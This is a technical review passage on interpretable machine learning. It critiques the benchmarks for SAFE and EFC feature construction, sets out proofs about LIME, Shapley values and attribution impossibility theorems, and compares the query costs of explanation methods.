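
Partial dependence can mislead when features are correlated, because it averages over unrealistic combinations of values. For such data, the rSAFE documentation for *safe_extraction* strongly recommends accumulated local effects. This method calculates the average change in the prediction over each small interval of a feature, using only the rows in that interval, and then adds up these averages.

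Gosiewska and colleagues designed SAFE's final glass-box model to make its own predictions, not to describe the black box, so SAFE's benchmarks measure accuracy rather than fidelity. SAFE is therefore a way to build an interpretable model with help from a black box, much like the insurance model of Henckaerts and colleagues. Confusingly, Gosiewska and colleagues call the flexible, opaque model the "surrogate". The journal version, Gosiewska, Kozak and Biecek's *Simpler is better* (2021), calls it the "supervisor".

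ResponsibleML's *Simplify your model* (2021) uses SAFE to help predict hotel booking cancellations. Using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) as the flexible model, SAFE divided the week of arrival into five seasons, with the fewest cancellations between weeks 22 and 39. It also merged the two types of deposit, so the new feature shows only whether a guest had paid one. Hotel staff could understand both features without training.

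The post measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Logistic regression had a test AUC of 0.5 on the original 26 variables and 0.68 on SAFE's 22. The post gives no figure for the random forest, so it's unclear how much predictive power is lost by using the simpler model instead.

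### SAFE's benchmark results

Gosiewska and colleagues first tested SAFE on 500 artificial cases with one numerical feature and one categorical feature with 40 categories. The outcome depended on the numerical feature through steps at −3 and 2.5, and on which of three groups the category belonged to. SAFE divided the numerical feature into three ranges and grouped the categories almost correctly. Plain logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.736, boosted trees 0.960 and logistic regression on SAFE's features 0.976.

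This is weak evidence that SAFE can beat the black box. The true relationship had exactly the form that SAFE's features can express. The researchers used only one split into training and test data, tried 25 penalties, and kept the one that worked best on the test data. If the test set was a quarter of the data, the difference between 0.960 and 0.976 is two cases out of 125. On two real regression datasets, about the energy efficiency of buildings and the resistance of yachts, the SAFE model's squared error was about 5 and 2.5 times that of the boosted trees.

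Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, ran a larger benchmark on 30 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, with ten splits each. All the tasks had two classes. They used three flexible models: boosted trees with default settings, boosted trees with tuned settings, and a support vector machine, which classifies a new case by its similarity to selected training cases. Each one supplied features for a separate logistic regression. The following table gives the mean AUC on six of the datasets:

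| Dataset | Plain logistic regression | Tuned boosting | SAFE from tuned boosting | Support vector machine | SAFE from support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| electricity | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| eeg-eye-state | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| credit-g | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| monks-problems-1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
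| scene | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Over all 30 datasets, the SAFE model from tuned boosting had a higher AUC than plain logistic regression on 9, the same AUC to two decimals on 6, and a lower one on 15. The results on electricity and eeg-eye-state, where SAFE recovered about two thirds of the gap between plain logistic regression and tuned boosting, were not typical. A team can easily check whether SAFE improves on plain logistic regression by comparing the two models on held-out data.

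Gosiewska and Biecek compared the AUCs of the flexible models and the SAFE models with Wilcoxon rank-sum tests. The p-values were 0.458 for default boosting, 0.119 for tuned boosting and 0.109 for the support vector machine, and they concluded that SAFE causes no significant decrease in general. But a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a difference. To show equivalence, they would have had to choose a tolerable loss in AUC, say 0.01, and show that the actual loss was very unlikely to exceed it.

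The rank-sum test is particularly weak here because it treats the two lists of AUCs as unrelated samples. Some datasets are easy and others are nearly impossible to predict, and this variation hides small but consistent losses. Comparing the models dataset by dataset reveals them. To two decimals, SAFE scored lower than tuned boosting on 22 datasets, the same on 8 and higher on none. If neither model were better, the probability of such a one-sided result would be less than one in a million. The median loss was only 0.01, but the mean was about 0.04, and the loss exceeded 0.1 on three datasets.

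### Counting parameters

The same benchmark measured interpretability as the inverse of the number of parameters. Gosiewska and Biecek counted the coefficients of the logistic regression and the training cases stored by the support vector machine. For boosting, they counted four parameters per tree (the feature, the threshold and the values of the two leaves), so default boosting, with 100 trees, had 400 parameters. The SAFE models were significantly more interpretable by this measure, with p-values below $10^{-12}$.

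Parameter counts work best for comparing models of the same form. On one split of the credit-risk dataset credit-g, SAFE reduced logistic regression from 49 parameters to 25. The remaining coefficients are easy to read. Relative to a loan shorter than 12 months, a term of 12 to 30 months multiplies the predicted odds by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.58), and a longer term multiplies them by about 3.0 (coefficient 1.11). The SAFE model had a higher AUC on this split (0.79 against 0.78) but a lower average AUC over all ten splits (0.77 against 0.79).

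Parameter counts can be misleading when comparing different kinds of model. Each boosted tree in this benchmark had only one split, so the whole model is a sum of functions of single features. With 5 features, its 400 parameters could be drawn as five curves, which most people would find easier to read than a list of 25 coefficients. The count also doesn't reflect what the features mean, since "loan longer than 30 months" and the squared sum of a room's temperature and height would each add one coefficient.

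### Two failures with different causes

On monks-problems-1, the AUC fell from 1.00 for the support vector machine to 0.71 for SAFE, because SAFE transforms one feature at a time. The dataset describes imaginary robots, which are in the positive class if their head and body have the same shape or their jacket is red. For every head shape, one of the three body shapes matches, so an accurate model's average prediction is the same for all head shapes, which gives SAFE no basis for distinguishing them.

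A quarter of all robots have red jackets, and a third of the others have matching shapes, so half of all robots are positive, and half of those have red jackets. A model that uses only jacket colour therefore ranks a random positive robot above a random negative robot half of the time and ties them otherwise, which gives an AUC of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The SAFE models scored between 0.70 and 0.72, about as well as plain logistic regression.

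Boosting did no better than 0.72 on this dataset, because trees that split only once can't represent a match between two features either. Of the three flexible models in the benchmark, only the support vector machine could learn interactions, so the comparisons with boosting did not measure how much SAFE loses by ignoring them. Gosiewska and Biecek propose extracting interactions as a future extension, and the rSAFE package index, *Surrogate-Assisted Feature Extraction*, now lists a function for detecting them.

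On the tic-tac-toe dataset, SAFE had an AUC of only 0.74, while tuned boosting reached 1.00. Plain logistic regression also reached 1.00 without any interactions, so a lack of interactions does not explain SAFE's low score. The dataset contains the 958 possible final boards of games in which x moves first, and the task is to recognise wins for x. Each feature records whether a square holds an x, an o or nothing. The board has one more x than o when x wins, and equal numbers when o wins. Adding 1 for every x and subtracting 1 for every o therefore separates the wins for x from the wins for o, and misclassifies only the 16 draws.

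This score requires three distinct values per square, and SAFE probably merged some of them. rSAFE's *safely_transform_categorical* chooses the number of groups with the gap statistic, which checks whether the groups are tighter than groups in random data. Each feature has only three categories, which gives the statistic little data. If SAFE merges "o" with "empty", the model can no longer compare the numbers of x's and o's. Counting the x's gives an AUC of about 0.64, and a model that weights the squares differently could do somewhat better, which would fit the observed 0.74.

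On the scene dataset, SAFE also did much worse than plain logistic regression, so missing interactions can't be the main cause there either. ResponsibleML's description of SAFE includes an optional step that selects from the original and transformed features. That step might have prevented both losses, since the original features were sufficient.

### EFC and combinations of features

*Feature construction using explanations of individual predictions* (Vouk, Guid and Robnik-Šikonja, 2023) presents EFC (explainable feature construction), a method that combines features. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, so EFC uses attributions to decide which ones to try. It assumes that features with large attributions for the same prediction may interact.

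EFC first trains a black box, by default boosted trees, and computes attributions for up to 500 cases, usually from the smaller class. For each case, it scales the absolute attributions to sum to 1 and selects the features with the largest ones until their total passes a threshold. It repeats this for several thresholds and keeps the groups of features that occur often enough. Within each group, EFC builds new features, such as "A and B", "A is less than B", a rule with several conditions, or a count of how many conditions are true. It then ranks the new features by how well they predict the class.

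Vouk and colleagues illustrate this with six on-off features. If $A_1=0$, the class is 1 when $A_2$ and $A_3$ are both on; if $A_1=1$, it is 1 when $A_4$ and $A_5$ are both on. $A_6$ is irrelevant. In one case with $A_1=0$, the scaled attributions were 0.325 for $A_3$, 0.321 for $A_2$ and 0.229 for $A_1$. A threshold of 0.6 gives the group $\{A_2,A_3\}$, and 0.7 adds $A_1$. From the larger group, EFC built the feature "$A_2$ and $A_3$ are on and $A_1$ is off", which is the $A_1=0$ half of the true rule.

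In tests on ten artificial datasets, EFC kept irrelevant features out of its groups on eight. Decision trees were already almost perfect on most of the datasets, but on one, a decision tree's accuracy rose from 34%, about the same as guessing, to 88% after EFC added comparisons between features. That dataset divides a square into nine smaller squares and assigns one of three classes to each, so neither coordinate is informative by itself. Its labels contained 10% noise, which left little room for further improvement. On another dataset, where the features were independent given the class, EFC still found groups, because several strong features can have large attributions without interacting.

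Vouk and colleagues also used 30 real datasets. EFC adds its features to the original ones, and an optional selection step removes weak ones. The mean accuracies were:

| Classifier | Original features | With all EFC features | With selected EFC features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 81.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.8% | 75.8% | 79.9% |
| Linear support vector machine | 82.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
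| Random forest | 85.1% | 85.1% | 86.9% |

Boosted trees on the original features reached 86.8%, so a single decision tree with EFC's features made up about half of the difference. The improvements were significant for decision trees and naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, but not for the other two classifiers. On a dataset of nursery school applications, the accuracy of naive Bayes fell from 90% to 54% with all of EFC's features, probably because it treated many overlapping features as separate evidence. Feature selection brought it back to 90%.

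EFC did well on both datasets where SAFE had problems. On tic-tac-toe, it raised the linear support vector machine's accuracy from 98.3%, which counting x's and o's would achieve, to 99.8%. On the first monks problem, it raised accuracy from 75% to 88%. An exhaustive search through all combinations reached 100% there, so EFC's shortcut missed at least one useful combination.

EFC is much faster than exhaustive search on larger problems. Exhaustive search failed to finish within three hours per fold on 15 of the 30 datasets. On a Japanese credit dataset, it took 1,046 seconds, compared with 3 for EFC, though it was slightly faster than EFC on two of the smallest datasets. Where exhaustive search did finish, decision trees averaged 87.4% accuracy with its features and 87.0% with EFC's.

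### Whether generated features stay readable

Better features can reduce the number of rules in a model without making it simpler. When Vouk and colleagues trained rule sets on the enriched data, the average number of rules fell from 29 to 20, but the number of attributes per rule rose from 4.0 to 5.7. The total number of attributes across all rules therefore hardly changed, from 116 to 114. SAFE's ranges and groups each involve only one original feature, so they are less likely to become unwieldy.

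Vouk and colleagues also asked a professor of finance to rate features that EFC had built for predicting the credit ratings of 223 Slovenian companies. The professor scored 25 of EFC's rules and ratios from 0 (pointless) to 3 (very strong), along with 10 sums, differences and comparisons as controls. All 13 rules and 11 of the 12 ratios scored at least 2, and none of the controls scored above 1. EFC also rediscovered earnings divided by interest, a standard ratio that an expert had added to the data by hand.

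This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion, and the professor did not see the rules as EFC generated them. Vouk and colleagues had replaced the numerical thresholds with "high" and "low" and left out features containing "or", which they considered harder to interpret. The ratings also show that a feature can predict well without being meaningful. One control was a company's ratio of net debt to earnings minus its current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term liabilities). The professor rated it pointless, although it had one of the highest predictive scores on the list.

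Bouadi (2024), in *Interpretable Feature Engineering for Structured Data*, requires every new feature to be interpretable, meaning that experts can understand it and relate it to concepts in their field. Bouadi approximates this definition with a yes-or-no test. A program looks up each proposed feature in a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relations between them. The program rejects the feature if the graph implies that it is not interpretable. When the graph has too little information about the feature, the program rejects it if its unit of measurement is unknown.

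One of Bouadi's two systems, KRAFT, learns by trial and error which transformations improve a model's predictions, and the test removes unreadable features. The other, ReaGen, gives several large language models a description of the dataset and related facts from external sources. The language models propose features and justify each one, and ReaGen keeps the features that pass the test and improve prediction on held-out data. Bouadi reports that both systems beat earlier automatic methods on every dataset, but gives no expert ratings of the features.

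A test like this should reject the sum of a temperature and a height, which has no recognised unit. It might well accept the difference between two financial ratios, which the professor considered pointless, because both ratios are plain numbers. Language models could propose more meaningful features because they can use the names and descriptions of the columns, whereas SAFE and EFC use only the data and the black box's predictions. But ReaGen doesn't use the black box at all. To use its features in an explanation, a team would still have to fit a surrogate to the black box's predictions and measure the surrogate's fidelity.

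## Mathematical results on what surrogates can and cannot reveal

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, while a benchmark covers only the datasets and models in it. The value of a proof therefore depends on whether real black boxes meet its assumptions. Since 2020, researchers have used proofs to determine what LIME computes, to compare it with other methods, and to show that some questions about a black box cannot be answered from attributions alone.

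### LIME's coefficients in closed form

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME's coefficients for tabular data converge to as the number of samples grows. They assumed a linear black box, $f(x)=a^\top x+b$, normally distributed samples with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, and no penalty on complexity. As in the software, the surrogate only registers whether each feature lies in the same range as the case $\xi$. LIME's exponential weights here have a kernel width, or bandwidth, of $\nu$:

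$$\pi(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-\xi\|^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

Multiplying a normal distribution by this kernel gives another normal distribution, which makes an exact formula possible. For feature $j$, the new mean and variance are

$$\tilde\mu_j=\frac{\nu^2\mu_j+\sigma^2\xi_j}{\nu^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=\frac{\nu^2\sigma^2}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the coefficient simplifies to

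$$\beta_j=a_j\left(E[x_j\mid\text{in the range}]-E[x_j\mid\text{outside it}]\right),$$

where both averages use the reweighted distribution. If the black box ignores a feature, $a_j$ is zero and so is the coefficient. In a test with $f=10x_1-10x_2$ and eight irrelevant features, the theoretical coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and zero for the other eight. The two slopes are equally steep, so the difference in size comes only from where the case lies within its ranges.

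The two averages can also be equal. This happens when $\tilde\mu_j$ is exactly in the middle of the range, and LIME then gives the feature a coefficient of zero however steep the slope. Suppose a feature has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and slope 1, and the case has the value 0.5, in the range from 0 to 0.674 (the third quarter of the data). The formula gives:

| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Coefficient |
|---|---|
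| 0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 |

At a bandwidth of 0.5, a reader would probably conclude that higher feature values lower the prediction, although they raise it everywhere. In Garreau and von Luxburg's test, changing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation but not the first. The surrogate also usually fails to match the model's prediction for the case being explained, because it gives the same value to every point whose features fall in the same ranges.

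By default, LIME's software instead measures distance by counting how many of a sample's feature values fall outside the ranges that contain the explained case's values. Each feature then contributes the same weight to all samples in a given range, and for a linear black box with independent features, the coefficients do not depend on the bandwidth. This distance measure can still hide a feature if the user changes the number of ranges. With three equally likely ranges and a symmetric distribution, the feature's averages inside and outside the middle range are equal, so its coefficient is zero for every case in that range.

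Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default version in a second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). For linear black boxes, this version's coefficients are also proportional to the black box's slopes, but they found misleading artefacts when the black box divides the input space into blocks, as decision trees do. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a closed form for LIME's explanations of text models, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, LIME's weight for an image patch is close to the sum of the integrated gradients in that patch.

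All of these formulas describe the limit of many samples. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain number of samples is enough for LIME to get close to this limit. That number includes a factor of $2^{4d}$ for $d$ features, which is about a trillion for ten features, but the proof does not show that LIME needs that many samples.

### No explanation is best on every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods solve the same kind of problem. Each looks for the readable model $g$ that minimises the expected loss

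$$E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is now a random change to the case $x_0$, and $\mathcal Z$ is the distribution of such changes. The methods differ in $\mathcal Z$ and in the loss, which compares either predictions or slopes. For a linear black box, the choice of $\mathcal Z$ alone can reverse the order of the features. Take $f=3x_1+x_2$ and the case $(2,10)$:

| Methods | Changes to the case | Attributions |
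|---|---|---|
| Gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Small random amounts added | 3 and 1 |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | Features set to zero | 6 and 10 |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | All features scaled towards zero together | 6 and 10 |

This version of LIME does not use ranges. The first row gives the effect of increasing each feature by one unit, and the other two rows give the effect of removing the feature.

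Han and colleagues then proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the smallest worst-case error that any readable model in $\mathcal G$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. This follows from the definition of $d$, because every readable model has an error at least that large at some point, and any neighbourhood containing that point will do. For example, if $f(x)=|x|$ between −1 and 1 and the readable models are straight lines, the best line is constant at ½ and has a worst error of ½, so $d(f,\mathcal G)=½$. The line $g(x)=x$ fits $f$ perfectly for positive inputs but has an error of 2 at −1.

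This result is modest because the second neighbourhood may be far from the case and of no interest. It means that no explanation is best for all purposes, but someone who has chosen a neighbourhood can still compare methods on it.

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods with a test they call model recovery. If the black box is itself a readable model of the kind the explanation is allowed to use, the explanation should reproduce it. On continuous data, the methods in the first row of the table pass for linear models and the others fail. But 6 and 10 are correct answers if the question is what happens when a feature is set to zero, so the test partly reflects a preference for slopes. A stronger objection to switching features on and off is that it can miss an effect entirely. For $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$, the prediction is 0 whether the feature is on or off, although the slope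 there is about −3.1.

The same dependence affects evaluations. Using a neural network that predicts life expectancy, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method rated least important, and counted a small change in the prediction as a success. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best when those features were set to zero, and gradients and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added to them. The choice of perturbation can therefore determine which method does best in such a test.

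### The Shapley axioms

A method can also be justified by its properties, without reference to any neighbourhood. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule for dividing a payoff satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who always contribute the same amount get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
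- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the shares in each.

In a game that pays 1 if everyone in a group $T$ takes part and 0 otherwise, players outside $T$ get nothing by the dummy axiom, and each member of $T$ gets $1/|T|$ by symmetry and efficiency. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity fixes the shares in every game.

Efficiency means that an explanation's attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is useful to an insurer who has to account for every euro of a price. LIME's coefficients do not have this property in general. But the axioms apply only once someone has defined the payoff for each set of known features, and they do not determine how to fill in the unknown ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying a common set of axioms tend to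 produce similar attributions. Two of them may therefore agree simply because they share assumptions, which limits what their agreement can prove.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Many users want to know whether the prediction would rise if a feature rose, which the axioms do not cover. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attributions that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency. "Linear" here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

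Suppose an insurer's black box predicts costs from annual mileage. We want to explain its prediction for a driver who covers 10,000 km, and half of the reference drivers cover 5,000 km and half 20,000 km. The mileage attribution must equal the driver's prediction minus the average prediction for the reference drivers. If the predictions are 450 at 5,000 km, 500 at 10,000 km and 550 at 20,000 km, the attribution is 0. One model with these predictions might rise steadily with mileage, while another falls from 520 at 9,000 km to 480 at 11,000 km. The attribution is 0 for both, although driving slightly less would lower the predicted cost only under the first. Raising both reference predictions by 100 changes the attribution to −100 without changing either model's predictions near 10,000 km.

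Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this construction works for any two local behaviours and any attribution value. They assumed that some reference data lie outside the interval of interest and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent. Now suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the same for the second. Then

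$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1,$$

and tossing a coin already achieves 1.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently small neighbourhood, the gradient reliably distinguishes models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not.

### Trained models and questions stated in advance

This may be a worst case, and training may rarely produce a model that rises in general but falls around one particular driver. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves open whether the structure of trained models helps, but they offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond the worst case.

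One result averages over the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under a condition on the reference data, the attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope with probability between 1/4 and 1/2. These models are simple formulas and were not trained on data.

The other is an experiment with neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per network, Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether a positive attribution meant that raising the feature would raise the prediction. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME without ranges sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

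This part of the experiment is weaker evidence against Shapley values than it appears. For a linear model, the Shapley value is the slope times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so it is negative for a low-mileage driver even when mileage raises the price. A test that uses only the attribution would therefore be close to guessing even on linear models, if cases fall above and below the average equally often. A careful reader would first divide the attribution by that difference to recover the slope. The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation, since they were generally better when the reference point was each feature's minimum, which no case can be below. The theorem is unaffected because it allows any way of using the attribution.

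*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas attributions to groups of features can.

A better defence of explanation in general is that many questions can be answered directly once they are stated precisely. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the prediction by 0.01 or more, or never changes it at all. If the prediction cannot change faster than the feature does, five evenly spaced queries are enough, because a change of 0.01 needs at least 0.01 of the feature's range to build up, so one of the queries will detect it. For ten features that can all change at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would find over 90% of such sensitivities without false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially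 with the number of features, so this approach works best for narrow questions.

### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked what an explanation adds to the prediction. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions that the black box might be, given what the reader already knows. After seeing the prediction, the reader can exclude every function with a different value at $x_0$. After seeing the explanation, the reader can also exclude every function that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step reduces the Rademacher complexity of the remaining functions, a measure of how well they can fit random labels on $n$ random points.

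The answer depends on $\mathcal F$. If the reader knows that the black box is linear, the prediction and slopes at $x_0$ determine it. If it could be any differentiable function, the slopes at $x_0$ are uninformative about predictions elsewhere, because one can change a function's slopes at $x_0$ without changing the function outside a tiny region around it. If the slope can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the prediction and slopes at $x_0$ limit the predictions at other points, and standard calculus gives the limits. For one feature with a slope of 2 at $x_0$ and $\beta=1$, moving 0.1 changes the prediction by 0.2, give or take 0.005.

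Shapley values depend on more of the input space, but they are no more informative for sufficiently complex models. They are informative for decision trees of limited depth (for large enough $n$), but not for trees of unlimited depth. The proof relies on the fact that the Shapley values at $x_0$ depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep tree can surround each of the $n$ points with a leaf small enough to avoid those inputs, so it can give the points any labels without changing the Shapley values.

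This notion of information is stricter than most readers would expect. Günther and colleagues also prove that Anchors' rules with a precision below 1 are uninformative for trees of any depth, because a tree chosen after the test points can place its exceptions exactly at those points. But if the black box is fixed first and the rule has a precision of 95%, a new random case that satisfies the rule gets the same label with 95% probability, which is useful to know. Similarly, when a black box is a sum of functions of single features, Shapley values give the exact contribution of each function relative to its average. Günther and colleagues still prove that these values are uninformative if the functions can be trees of any depth, since the values reveal nothing about other customers.

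Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation needs to concern only one decision. They answer that explanation algorithms examine the black box at other inputs too, so one should judge an algorithm by what its explanations reveal about those inputs. This standard is reasonable for a regulator who wants to find a discriminatory rule, but less so for a customer who asks how a price was calculated. Their framework also determines only whether explanations provide information, and they leave measuring how much to future work.

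Two kinds of explanation are informative even without a limit on complexity. One is a rule with a precision of 1 that covers a positive share of cases. The other is the closest input with a different label, because every closer input must then have the original label. Practical software rarely guarantees that it has found the closest one. For some kinds of data, an exact rule may not exist. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) gives a condition for when exactly sufficient explanations are possible on structured data such as graphs. For functions with bounded slopes, a slope is informative if it comes with a guarantee that it changes only gradually within a stated distance, so information about stability can make up for a lack of knowledge about the model.

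### Auditing explanations from a distance

A rejected job applicant usually cannot query the employer's model and may not trust the employer's explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who receives only a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the explanation for each. A local explanation here consists of a region $R_x$ around the case and a simple classifier $g_x$. The explanation's local loss is the share of cases in the region for which $g_x$ and the model disagree. The auditor has to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above a threshold.

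The main obstacle is the size of the regions. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the auditor needs a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. With fewer, the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least one third for some classifier and set of explanations. To check an explanation, the auditor needs to see other cases in its region, and with too few of them, the auditor can't distinguish classifiers that follow the explanations to different degrees. The proof assumes that at least one feature is continuous and that $\lambda$ is small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditing procedure for which the required number of cases grows at about the same rate.

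With many features, the region where a local explanation is accurate can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. An Anchors rule that covers 5% of loan applicants is much easier to audit because far more cases fall within its region.

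The result depends on the auditor's limited access. An auditor who can choose which inputs to submit could draw 1,000 from the region and estimate the local loss there to within about 3 percentage points, however few real applicants fall inside it. But the company would have to state the region. LIME's list of weights does not include one, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg left Shapley values out of their framework because it is unclear what region and classifier those values correspond to.

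### Retrained models and limited queries

Other recent proofs concern changes in the black box itself. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider two strongly correlated features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining with another random seed can produce an equally good model that relies more on the other feature. A faithful ranking of the features must then reverse, while a stable ranking must stay the same. A tie is ruled out if the ranking is complete, meaning that it orders every pair. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete. The proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues verified it with the proof checker Lean.

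They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the features are interchangeable. That average describes the training procedure, but a customer whose loan was refused by one model needs an explanation of that model. If retraining changes which feature the model uses, the explanation should change too. Stability across retrained models is therefore a different criterion from stability across repeated runs of the explanation method on the same model.

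Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat the unknown explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel, which can carry only a limited amount of information about it. Identifying the $k$ relevant features among $d$ takes

$$\log_2\binom{d}{k}\ \text{bits},$$

or about 21 bits for 5 of 50 image patches and 31 bits for 5 of 200. They prove that if an explanation requires more bits per query than a query can supply, the probability of error approaches 1 for every possible method. Finer patches may therefore make an explanation less reliable on the same budget.

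They treat everything the linear surrogate cannot fit as random noise, and describe the result as a lower bound on what a query can supply. Proving that a real explanation is impossible would require an upper bound, so a budget that looks too small in this calculation may still be sufficient. For example, if the black box is exactly linear and has no noise, 51 well-chosen queries determine the weights of all 50 patches. In some of their simulations, regressions like those in LIME and Kernel SHAP fail even though the budget is sufficient in principle, which suggests that better fitting could help.

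### What a fidelity claim has to specify

These proofs affect how to use fidelity as a criterion, although they do not rank the methods. As the example of $x^2$ showed, an R² means little without the neighbourhood and the permitted features. A claim of fidelity should also state how the method fills in missing features. Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods by such choices and propose a checklist for reporting them. A claim of fidelity should also state which question the surrogate is meant to answer, because a surrogate can match the black box closely on average and still give the wrong direction for one feature.

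For a loan applicant, three common questions lead to different neighbourhoods and different checks:

| Question | Relevant inputs | Suitable explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a slightly higher income help? | The same applicant with slightly different incomes | A slope, or the predictions themselves | Query the black box at those incomes |
| Why is this prediction below average? | Combinations of the applicant's features with those of reference applicants | Shapley values | Recalculate with more samples and the same reference applicants |
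| Which facts are enough for this decision? | Applicants who satisfy the proposed rule | An Anchors rule | Measure the rule's precision on new applicants |

A complete claim for the first question might be that the surrogate's predictions differ from the black box's by at most one percentage point on 100 queries, with incomes evenly spaced within 5% of the applicant's own and all other features unchanged. Someone with access to the black box can repeat that measurement for another method and compare the results.

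## Computational cost: query counts, complexity and timings

Checking a fidelity claim takes queries, and producing the explanation usually takes many more. How much this matters depends on the user, so a single figure for speed isn't enough. A bank clerk needs one explanation within seconds, while an auditor may be able to wait overnight but need a million.

### Fitting, explaining and querying

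The time a method needs to explain $N$ predictions is roughly

$$T(N)=F+N(qt+h).$$

Here $F$ is the one-off cost of fitting before the first explanation, $q$ is the number of queries per explanation, $t$ is the time the black box takes to answer one query, and $h$ is the method's own calculation for each explanation, such as a regression. LIME has almost no one-off cost, but it repeats its default 5,000 queries for every table row. A global surrogate makes all its queries in advance. The following table ignores $h$ and gives the querying time for 1,000 predictions:

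| Method | Queries | At 1 millisecond per query | At 1 second per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global surrogate fitted on 10,000 queries | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| LIME with 5,000 queries per prediction | 5 million | 83 minutes | 58 days |
| Exact Shapley values for 20 features | 1.05 billion | 12 days | 33 years |

This global surrogate needs as many queries as two LIME explanations. That low query count is an advantage only if the surrogate's fidelity is good enough near the cases that people ask about.

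A method can make more queries than the number of samples in its settings. For example, Kernel SHAP with 1,000 samples makes 100,000 queries if it averages over 100 reference rows.

### Why seconds compare badly

Timings depend on the software as well as the method. Yang (2021), in *Fast TreeSHAP*, computed Shapley values for tree models 1.5 times as fast as the standard algorithm, and 2.5 times as fast with a second version that uses slightly more memory. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a speedup of 15 to 30 times over both Yang's software and the standard library. All these programs are meant to produce the same numbers, so the differences in speed are not evidence for or against Shapley values as a kind of explanation.

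Fast software can also be inaccurate. *QuadraSHAP* measured the gap between the sum of one fast competing program's attributions and the total that the efficiency axiom requires. The gap was less than a trillionth for trees with 10 leaves, but about 10 for trees with 10,000 leaves.

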